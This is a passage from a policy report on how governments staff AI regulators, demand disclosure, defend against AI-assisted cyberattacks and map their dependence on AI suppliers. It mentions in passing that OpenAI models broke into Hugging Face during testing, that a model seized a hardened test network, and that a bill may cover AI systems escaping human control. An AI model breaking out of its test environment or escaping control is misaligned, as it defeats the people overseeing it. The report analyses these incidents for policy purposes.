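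The timing was unfortunate, because the office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The other enforcement unit, which handles regulation and compliance, brought the total to 71.

The EU's AI Office is adding staff slowly. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications until 8 September for about 40 posts to be filled during 2027, if the budget allows. Candidates must pass the EU's standard selection tests, and those hired will get one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in total. The posts include roles for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists.

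If the office filled every post and nobody left, the two units would have 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The planned recruitment would fall short of both figures, though neither is a precise measure of need.

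A simple reform would let candidates start on temporary contracts and take the standard tests later. The Commission would stop losing people who have already decided to accept less money, and it wouldn't have to match industry pay.

### American cuts and lost leaders

CAISI's recent history shows how quickly a government can lose capacity. Fortune reported in February 2025 that the Trump administration planned to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. The administration later set up the US Tech Force to bring technologists into government. According to the business news outlet PYMNTS, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how officials could reconcile this recruitment with the earlier firings, which had left technologists "very nervous about working in government".

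CAISI then lost two directors in four months. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director has run the centre since. The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

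NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the centre as "a startup within government", much as Hogarth described AISI. But none of the centre's six teams was hiring at the end of September.

Money is part of the reason. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, and a loan from a government technology fund brought its budget to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical specialist costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the $10 million would pay for 28 specialists and leave almost nothing for computing. IFP thinks CAISI needs $26 million a year to do its most important work and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it.

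Support for a larger budget is bipartisan. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House committee unanimously backed a bill to give CAISI a legal basis and $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the budget should eventually be close to $100 million. A legal basis would make the centre harder for a future administration to abolish, which might reassure job candidates.

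### Ways round the pay scale

Governments can recruit specialists without changing pay for the whole civil service. American agencies can pay senior scientists above the standard limit, and Congress has let some agencies hire directly, without the usual ranking of candidates. The America First Policy Institute argues that strong protections against dismissal discourage agencies from hiring at all, because a bad hire is hard to remove. Short appointments reduce that risk but offer less of the job security that attracts people to public service.

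A secondment avoids the pay problem because the specialist's usual employer lends them to the government and often keeps paying them. CAISI can borrow people from universities and other agencies, though IFP considers this a stopgap that couldn't sustain even the smaller version of the centre. A secondment from an AI company would bring more current knowledge, but the specialist would be helping to regulate the company that pays them.

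In a reserve corps, specialists would keep their ordinary jobs, train with a regulator for a week or two each year, and work for it full time during an emergency. The government would have to vet them in advance, since a six-month clearance would come too late in a three-week crisis. The corps would also need enough members from universities and smaller firms to avoid relying on the company at the centre of the crisis. It would be cheap to keep ready, but it couldn't handle routine supervision.

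### What companies have to disclose

Even a well-staffed regulator can do little if it learns about AI systems from the news. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026).

Three American states and the EU now require the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. Their main tool is the safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous.

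| Law | Main duties | Start | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | The public; the state's emergency services office |
| New York's RAISE Act | Register with the state; publish a safety framework | January 2027 | The public; a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Independent auditors |
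| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Keep technical documents; publish a summary of training data; assess and reduce severe risks in the most advanced models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | The AI Office |

The state laws also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That fine is less than a day's revenue for a company that large, so the threat to its reputation probably matters more.

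Winter and Bullock cite the California and New York laws as a sign that such measures are politically realistic. But a published framework helps only if someone compares it with what the company does. A state official without technical training could confirm that a developer has published a framework, but couldn't tell whether its tests would detect a dangerous model. Even METR's reviewers, who had Anthropic's internal report, found that hard to judge.

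Illinois is the first state to deal with this directly. It requires an outside audit every year (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits suit a state with few specialists, because outsiders do the technical work. But auditors, like private evaluators, may go easy on a company whose business they want to keep. Illinois will still need a few people who can recognise a poor audit, and it has about a year to find them before the first audits begin.

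### Powers and who can use them

The EU goes furthest in giving its regulator the power to act on what it learns. Besides testing models and imposing fines, the AI Office can now order a company to correct a problem and, as a last resort, keep a model off the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after gaining these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about how they manage severe risks. About 70 people, who also have other duties, now have to read the answers, so the timing of the second round of questions will better show how fast the office can work.

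Regulators' powers under the EU AI Act also have gaps. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that the Hugging Face incident fell into a grey area because the Act mostly exempts testing before a model's release.

National authorities, not the AI Office, will supervise most AI products. If the bank in the earlier example were in France, a French authority would supervise its lending agent under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI that assesses whether people can afford credit. The EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for systems sold on their own, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

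National governments appear to need the extra time. Each had to name a single point of contact for AI supervision by 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had reportedly done so by March 2026. Naming a contact is much easier than hiring people who can examine a lending agent. Some of the others may have prepared without completing the paperwork, but many countries will probably start enforcing the rules without enough specialists.

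In the United States, CAISI has had good specialists but little influence. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models with human intentions. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government imposed export controls that took them offline. But the tests apparently had little effect on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders fought over in the White House.

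### One expert team or many?

A government with a limited number of AI specialists has to decide where to put them. A central team can afford expensive equipment, offer interesting work and let specialists learn from one another. A specialist inside a financial regulator knows lending law, sits near the investigators and can spot an AI problem in a case that nobody has identified as involving AI. But that person may have no other AI specialist to consult, and the regulator may have no replacement if they leave.

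Regulators can hire fewer model testers if they share them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 regulators each need a tester for ten weeks a year. If each hired its own, the government would need 20 testers, who would be idle or doing other work for most of the year. Together the regulators need 200 weeks of testing a year, which five people could do.

A team of five testers shared by 20 regulators couldn't run 20 separate investigations at once, so it relies on the regulators needing help at different times. A fault in a popular model could bring banks, hospitals and telephone companies to their regulators in the same week, but one investigation might then be enough, because all 20 regulators would need the same technical explanation. The shared team would find the fault, and each regulator would work out what it meant for its own industry.

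The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, interviewed regulators about what they lacked and, in *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), recommended a hub where they could share knowledge, train staff and call on pooled expertise. The hub would belong to a politically independent institution with its own AI researchers, so that no single regulator could control it.

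AISI now has much of the expertise such a hub would need, but it concentrates on frontier models. Unless it has spare staff and a duty to help regulators, it will probably evaluate the next frontier model before it helps a regulator with a lending case. The EU has gone further towards sharing expertise. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the AI Office, and the office's new recruits may also take part in joint investigations with national authorities.

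The best arrangement for Britain is probably a small AI team in each large regulator and a testing service shared by all regulators. Each team would notice problems, decide what questions the tests should answer and apply the results, while the shared service would do the testing. The service should have its own budget and agreed response times, because otherwise urgent work on frontier models would always come first. Small regulators could manage with one trained contact each. This arrangement would be useful even if AI stopped improving, because banks and hospitals already use systems that their regulators struggle to examine.

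### The risk of hiring from industry

Regulators that recruit from AI companies risk capture, which means serving the industry they are supposed to control. Former employees may still own shares in the company, hold its assumptions or hope to return. The Centre for Future Generations, which wants governments to hire from industry, considers it essential to have conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods, during which people who move between industry and government can't do certain work.

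Research on other regulators suggests that the danger is real but depends on the job. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. By contrast, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show off their skill, although there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

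The prospect of a job in industry could make an AI evaluator either stricter or more lenient. Finding a serious flaw in a famous model impresses future employers, as handling a difficult court case does for a lawyer. Deciding that a company's safety framework is adequate involves more discretion and attracts less notice, so it is more like a patent examiner's work. Regulators should therefore worry more about who decides whether test results are acceptable than about who runs the tests.

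Neither study tested a cooling-off rule, and a strict one would make it harder for AISI to recruit. Someone who served for two years and then had to stay out of the AI industry for another year would give up three years of industry pay for two years of government salary. Many of the best candidates would refuse. The few who accepted might be wealthy people with large shareholdings in AI companies, who would have the worst conflicts of interest.

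Narrower rules would deal with most of the risk with fewer drawbacks. New recruits could sell their shares in AI companies and stay out of decisions about their former employer for a year or two. Staff who leave could take jobs in industry but not lobby their old colleagues or work on any case they had handled. These rules would still restrict a small team, because there are only a few leading developers, so a recruit from one of them couldn't judge a large part of the field. A second reviewer from a university could take over those decisions.

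A regulator can also lose its independence to politicians. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

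A regulator that refused to hire from industry would still depend on AI companies, because its staff would have to ask them how their models work and would have little basis for doubting the answers. A former OpenAI engineer who can't work on OpenAI's models can still teach colleagues which questions to ask.

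## Which cyber defences pay off whatever AI can do?

Cyber resilience is the clearest no-regret investment. Attacks already cost governments money, and AI makes it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in their computer systems. The safest investments are measures that also protect against ordinary crime, equipment failure and human error. Replacing old systems is often worthwhile too, but it is so expensive that a government has to justify each replacement separately.

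### What attacks cost without better AI

British public bodies were suffering serious attacks before AI was much use to hackers. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes an attack on the British Library in October 2023 that had cost £600,000 in direct expenses by the following March. A year after the attack, the library was still rebuilding its systems. In June 2024, an attack on a supplier of pathology services to hospitals in south-east London led two hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

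Losses like these would continue even if AI progress stalled, so cyber defences can pass the IPCC's strict test, which counts only side benefits. Suppose offline backups cost a department £1 million a year and would save it £15 million in a serious attack. They pay for themselves if the department expects such an attack more than once every 15 years. If AI then made attacks three times as common, the backups would be worth three times as much, but they would have been worth buying anyway.

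AI is probably making attacks more common and more harmful. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that Britain would likely face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports on the company's study of recently discovered software flaws. The flaws that AI had found were more likely to let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine from a distance (remote code execution).

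### Britain's starting position

Until April 2023 the British government mostly relied on departments to assess their own cyber security. It then brought in independent reviewers, who by July 2024 had examined 58 systems that departments considered critical to their most important services. They found serious weaknesses in basic tasks, including keeping track of equipment, watching for intruders and planning how to respond to them. Officials told ministers that the cyber risk was extremely high.

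The review left out the oldest, or "legacy", systems because many of the recommended controls would not work on them. The government therefore knew least about the systems most likely to be weak. In March 2024, departments reported at least 228 legacy systems and rated 63 of them as high risk. For 120 of the 228, departments had no fully funded plan to fix the problems.

Central government was also short of cyber security staff. According to the National Audit Office, one in three posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24, and several departments had more than half their posts vacant. Some 70 per cent of the specialists who design secure systems were temporary. The government had given departments £1.3 billion for cyber security and old systems, but after January 2023 some cut back their security programmes to pay for other things.

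Some of this has improved. Narayan said in October 2026 that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time departments take to fix the weaknesses it identifies from 50 days to eight (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). This doesn't help legacy systems whose suppliers no longer issue fixes. At about the same time, the minister warned that attackers were "likely" to breach British defences (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*).

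Axios reported in June 2025 that about 1,000 people, nearly a third of the workforce, had left the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) since President Trump returned to office. They did much of the work of warning and helping other organisations, so hospitals and city governments also lost some protection.

### Seven defences in slow and fast futures

The table lists seven standard defences and the harm each one limits.

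| Defence | If AI progress stalls | If AI progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of systems | Forgotten servers that nobody maintains | Automated searches that find those servers first |
| Retiring unsupported systems | High running costs, known flaws with no fix | Many newly discovered flaws with no fix |
| Strong identity checks | Stolen and guessed passwords | Convincing fake messages to every employee |
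| Separate networks | One infected computer stopping a whole department | An intruder reaching everything within hours |
| Fast patching | Criminals reusing published flaws | Attacks within days or hours of a flaw becoming known |
| Tested backups | Ransomware, equipment failure, mistakes | More frequent destructive attacks |
| Manual fallback | Outages of any kind | Several services failing at once, for longer |

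An inventory records every system, the software it runs, who is responsible for it and whether anyone can reach it from the internet. It costs little, and the other defences depend on it, because nobody can repair or back up a server they have forgotten. It needs constant updating. A yearly list was tolerable when attackers searched for exposed systems by hand, but it will be less useful as they automate the search.

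Retiring unsupported systems reduces risk and cuts maintenance costs. The government estimated that in 2019 it spent nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT budget on keeping legacy systems running. But replacements are expensive. Suppose a new system costs £100 million, lasts ten years and saves £6 million a year in maintenance. To break even, it must also prevent £40 million of losses from attacks. If a successful attack would cost £50 million, the new system has to cut the annual chance of one by eight percentage points. That is plausible for an exposed system that pays benefits, but not for an old archive that hardly anyone uses. The archive would be worth replacing only if attacks became much more common, so replacing it now would be a low-regret investment at best. Meanwhile, the department could disconnect it from other systems.

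Strong identity checks stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password. A passkey, for example, is a secret that stays on the employee's phone or computer and works only with the genuine website. An employee fooled by a fake message still can't give the passkey away, so passkeys work just as well however persuasive AI becomes. They don't protect against flaws that let an attacker skip the login.

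Separating networks limits how far an intruder can go. A computer that answers public emails doesn't need to connect to the one that pays pensions. Part of the benefit is delaying intruders until someone notices them, which helps less as attackers get faster. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-secured network in five hours. Removing a connection is a more durable defence than guarding it, because even a very capable attacker can't use a connection that doesn't exist.

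Patching means installing a supplier's fix for a known flaw. When attackers move faster, quick patching prevents more exposure but may no longer prevent all of it. Suppose criminals start using a flaw 30 days after it becomes public. A department that takes 50 days to patch is exposed for 20 days, and one that takes eight is never exposed. If criminals need only one day, the slow department is exposed for 49 days and the fast one for seven, so patching quickly prevents 42 days of exposure instead of 20.

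Attackers may not have to wait for a flaw to become public. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough description of what it concerned, well before a fix was public. Developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, usually keep flaws secret while they write a fix, but this only works if outsiders can't find the flaw from a rumour. Departments can't patch a flaw until the fix is released, so they need defences that still work after an intruder gets in.

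Backups are useful whatever AI can do, provided that attackers can't reach them. An intruder who takes over a network in a few hours could delete every copy connected to it, so at least one copy should be offline. Staff also have to practise restoring it, because an untested backup may be incomplete or take weeks to load. Even a tested offline backup doesn't undo the theft of data.

Manual fallback means delivering a service without the usual computers. A benefits office could keep a protected list of last month's payments and ask the bank to repeat them. If 5 per cent of claimants' circumstances had changed, the office would have to correct those payments later, but that is much better than paying nobody. Practising the fallback and keeping spare staff for it cost money every year, but the list works whether a hacker, a flood or a faulty update stopped the computers.

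Slow defences will lose the most value as attackers speed up. These include monthly patching, intrusion alerts that nobody reads until morning, and risk assessments that stay in force for years. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the NCSC now thinks a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Old systems also lose the protection of obscurity. Few people know how they work, which used to deter attackers as well as repairers, but an AI model can easily study unfamiliar code.

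### What the DWP attack tested

ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026) reports that the DWP's internal systems came back on Friday, the day after the November attack, so staff could work, but the public portal was still down on Saturday. Downing Street said on Friday that it had no evidence of attacks on other departments.

Payments continued throughout, which is the purpose of separation and fallback planning. But the payment system itself didn't fail, and that would have been the hardest test. Outsiders also don't know how the attackers got in, so they can't tell from this case whether better identity checks, faster patching or newer systems would have stopped them. Claimants who needed to report a change of circumstances online had to wait or find another way, and a department that plans only for payments would overlook that disruption.

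### The British pilots

Defenders can use AI to look for flaws too. In 2026, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs with the science ministry, held weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used frontier models to search their own code. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* explains that they searched only code the government had already published, because staff could send it to AI companies with little extra checking.

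The organisers let each team build its own tools. One team passed every piece of code through six AI agents in turn, each checking the previous agent's work, before a person verified the results. Another ran conventional scanning software first, then asked the models to investigate what it had flagged, including whether several small weaknesses could combine into a serious one. A third turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into instructions that a model could reuse on new code.

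They reported 407 findings in a month. One of the worst would have let an outsider run programs inside the automated system behind an important government service, just by posting a comment. The centre says that departments have fixed all the critical weaknesses and that nobody appears to have exploited any of the 407.

The organisers spent £13,000 on AI use, or about £32 per finding. The total excludes the time of the people who checked and repaired the code, which probably cost much more. The agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could check them, so the teams had to choose carefully where to look and filter out weak results before a person saw them.

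Together with a second pilot, it produced 1,352 findings in 548 collections of code across 18 departments, according to Chapman (2026), *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*. The government is spending another £24 million to extend the work to more systems, especially high-risk ones that support essential services.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the pilots helped to find and fix over a thousand potential flaws, and the government says it has fixed every critical one. The total is hard to interpret because the government has not said how many of the findings were serious or which departments they came from. In the first pilot, departments already knew about some of the flaws and had protected against them in other ways. The pilots also had no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of the flaws conventional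 scanners would have found for less money.

The count also doesn't show how many flaws remain. In November, after both pilots, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reported that one outside researcher had found more than 100 serious ones. Many successful attacks don't need a flaw in the code, because someone has reused a password or left a cloud service open. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used models to look for that kind of mistake in its own research platform.

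The pilots were still worth their small cost however AI develops. Fixing a flaw this year protects a department even if AI progress stops, and that protection matters more if progress continues, because attackers could then find such flaws more easily. The £24 million is slightly riskier, because it pays off only if departments have enough staff to fix the flaws the models find.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

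In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used the model to find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think such defenders may have needed only a few weeks' head start.

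Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed substantially above the earlier trend in AISI's cyber tests. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but a much less clear practical gain in discovering them.

Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to turn them into working attacks. Epoch AI's doubts fit the results of the British pilots, where the Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that many models near the frontier scan code about equally well if people set the task up properly. So a government without access to the most advanced model can still do much of the useful work. Skill at exploiting flaws also helps defenders, though less, by showing which of many possible flaws are dangerous.

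Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers get a similar model. AISI estimated that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Four months is plenty of time for a company that can update millions of browsers overnight, but it does little to help a department that has a legacy system and no funded plan to fix it.

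### The cost of haste

Patching flaws quickly can also disrupt systems. Technology outages hit several large American organisations between 11 and 17 November 2026, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and protects secret government networks. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to its rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Jeremie Harris, who runs the security company Gladstone AI, also said that AI was speeding up patching and that rapid fixes could cause disruption, according to EconoTimes' *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Discovery as Attack Attribution Remains Difficult* (2026).

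Faulty patches will cause more outages as the number of patches grows. Suppose a department installs 400 patches a year and one in 200 causes an outage, so it has two outages a year. If AI raises the number of patches to 2,000, the department will have ten outages unless it catches more of the faulty patches beforehand. To get back to two, it would have to catch eight of those ten faulty patches. The British government has been preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave" of this kind, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

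Departments can install a patch on a few machines first, watch them for a day, and keep a quick way to undo it. They can also patch some systems sooner than others. A server reachable from the internet may need a patch within hours, even at some risk of an outage, while a payment system on a separate network can wait for proper testing. Good separation makes it safer to wait, and tested backups reduce the harm if a rushed patch fails. A target that rewards only speed would encourage staff to skip testing, so a minister who presents patching in eight days as a success should also publish how many outages the patches caused.

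### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The British government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024 to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and the digital services that companies rely on. The bill had not yet become law in October 2026, when ministers said they would explore changing it to deal with AI. The Cabinet Office says the changes could better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services, including against AI systems that escape human control. They might also cover near-miss reporting. Ministers still have to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the organisations that would have to comply.

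A legal duty to maintain basic cyber defences would be useful however AI develops, because when a water company neglects its defences, much of the harm falls on its customers. The usefulness of the clauses on escaped AI systems depends more on how AI develops. If arguments over them delayed the whole bill, the country would go without the basic protections for the sake of clauses that might not be needed. Parliament could avoid this by passing the basic duties now and giving ministers a limited power to add AI requirements later.

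### Who gains more from AI, attackers or defenders?

Defenders have an advantage over attackers because they can read their own code, get restricted models early and repair a flaw once for everyone who uses the software. Google (2026) told a committee of the US Congress in June that it had for years used its own AI tools to review and strengthen open-source software. AI can repair flaws as well as find them. The Record reported that in the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 deliberately planted flaws and patched 43 of them. The 54 were 77 per cent of the planted flaws, up from 37 per cent found a year earlier. The finalists then turned to real software and by the following March had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

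Attackers have advantages too, because they need only one flaw and don't have to test their work or ask anyone's permission. In March, the security experts Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos said AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). The problem was milder in the British pilots, but people still couldn't keep up with the agents' findings.

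AI helps defenders who can repair their systems quickly and hurts those who can't. A modern browser is probably becoming safer, while an unsupported benefits system is becoming more dangerous to run. The overall balance between attackers and defenders could shift either way as models get better at writing and testing repairs.

The basic investments are worth making whether AI favours defenders or attackers. If it favours defenders, a department still needs an inventory to know what to scan, and staff to check and install the repairs. If it favours attackers, the department needs these more urgently, along with separate networks, backups and fallback arrangements for the attacks that succeed. A long contract for a particular AI security product is riskier, because a better model might replace it within months. The money would be safer spent on permanent staff, since a third of the government's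 cyber posts were recently empty or temporary.

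## How can a government find out which AI suppliers it depends on?

A government can identify the AI suppliers it depends on by starting with its most important services and tracing each one to the software, model, cloud, chips and people behind it. A list of the companies it pays would be incomplete, because many of the companies it depends on have no contract with it. Mapping these dependencies is cheap and would be useful in almost any future. Remedies such as a second supplier or domestic computing cost much more, and few of them are no-regret investments.

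### Six layers of one service

Suppose a tax office uses an AI assistant to sort letters from taxpayers. Officials could name the company that sold it, but that company may use another firm's model and rent computers from a third. The table lists what the office should ask about each layer.

| Layer | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Service | What stops if the assistant stops? | Urgent letters wait unread |
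| Software supplier | Who sells and maintains the product? | The company goes bankrupt |
| Model | Which model and version does it use? | The developer retires that version |
| Cloud | Whose data centres run it, and where? | One outage stops several products |
| Chips | Does anyone guarantee enough computing power? | Larger customers get served first |
| Specialist staff | Who could repair or replace it? | Only the supplier's engineers understand it |

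Officials most easily overlook their dependence on suppliers' staff. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues point out in *Governing with AI* that AI companies outbid governments for talent, so knowledge of the systems is concentrated in the companies. Officials then often have to rely on a supplier's own assessment of its product.

A tax office can do little about its dependence on chip suppliers, because every large cloud provider relies on a few chip designers and on factories concentrated in Taiwan. It therefore makes sense for each department to trace its suppliers as far as the cloud provider, and for one central team to study chip supply for the whole government.

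### How to draw the map

The work has six steps:

1. List the critical services, starting with those whose failure would hurt people within days.
2. Trace each layer. Suppliers should state in writing which models and clouds they use, and officials should check bills and network records for AI tools that staff use without telling anyone.
3. Record the contract and the jurisdiction: when the contract ends, what uses it forbids, how much notice the supplier must give, and which governments could order it to stop.
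4. Estimate the time to replace each component, including purchasing, security approval, rebuilding and retraining.
5. Find shared points of failure by sorting the entries from all departments by model, by cloud and by software supplier.
6. Test a switch.

The time to replace a component matters only if the service can't manage without it for that long. A simple measure is:

Gap = time to replace − time the service can run without it

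If the tax office needs 120 days to replace its assistant, but staff could sort letters by hand for only 20 days before the backlog became unmanageable, the gap is 100 days. A tool that summarises meetings might also take 120 days to replace, but it has no gap because staff could do without it indefinitely. Officials should work on the longest gaps in the most important services.

Most estimates of replacement time will be guesses until somebody tries switching. The office could have both the current model and a possible replacement sort 1,000 old letters. Even if each sorted 95 per cent correctly, they could disagree on as many as 100, because each might get a different 50 wrong. Staff who had learned to catch the old model's mistakes would then have to learn to catch different ones.

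### Three suppliers, one cloud

Step five often changes the picture most. Suppose three suppliers provide 40, 30 and 30 per cent of a department's AI services. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

Suppliers: 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34

The index is 1 if a single company provides everything and approaches 0 if many small ones share the work. Three exactly equal suppliers would score 0.33, so the department seems to have spread its risk about as evenly as three suppliers allow. But all three run on the same cloud:

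Clouds: 1² = 1.0

The first figure does not show that the suppliers can fail together. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day through its own fault, independently of the others. All three would then fail together on one day in a million. If the cloud they share has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each day, all three fail together at least 5,000 times as often, or nearly two days a year.

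The same services can also have a different score at each layer. If the two suppliers with 40 and 30 per cent both build on one developer's model, the index for models is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A department that calculated only the supplier index would miss that the developer could disable 70 per cent of its AI services by withdrawing one model.

The index also counts a meeting summariser and a benefit payment system equally unless someone weights them by importance, and it ignores how long suppliers take to replace. A department with one supplier that it could replace in a day is safer than a department with three that would each take a year to replace. The index is still useful for spotting problems that deserve a closer look.

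### What replacing Claude required

The Pentagon learned how much it depended on the AI company Anthropic only after this had become hard to undo. Anthropic's Claude was then the only AI model authorised for classified work. The military accessed it partly through Palantir, a defence software company whose Maven system analyses intelligence and helps choose targets.

After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic described the question as routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, imagined the software refusing to work during the next operation and putting troops at risk. Michael told Defense Secretary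 Pete Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leadership realised that it had no alternative to Claude.

Talks over the contract broke down in February. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", which barred military contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon.

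A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing another model to replace Claude at the Pentagon was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But engineers also had to detach Claude from each piece of software that used it, and every replacement needed security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Kahn also worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

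A Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026) described the disruption in March. Palantir had built some of Maven's workflows with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, so it would have to rebuild parts of the system. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel, while others delayed the switch in the hope of a settlement. The Pentagon also ordered contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic, so it was still mapping some of its dependencies after it had decided to stop using the company's products.

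The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, but the Pentagon moved faster. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved, including all of Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hindered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

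Michael and Sankar both have reasons to describe the move as a success, and neither mentions what it cost. The Pentagon also has a huge budget, wartime urgency and several AI companies eager for its business, advantages that most departments lack. A benefits office in the same position should plan for more than seven months.

The government still depended on Amazon after switching from Claude to OpenAI's models. Claude had entered classified systems through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon. heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reports that the government began using the replacement models through Amazon's cloud. Keeping the same cloud probably made the switch easier, but an Amazon outage could stop the new models just as it could have stopped Claude.

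Michael has since called relying on a single model a mistake, whether or not there was a dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors.

### A supplier's legal position can change

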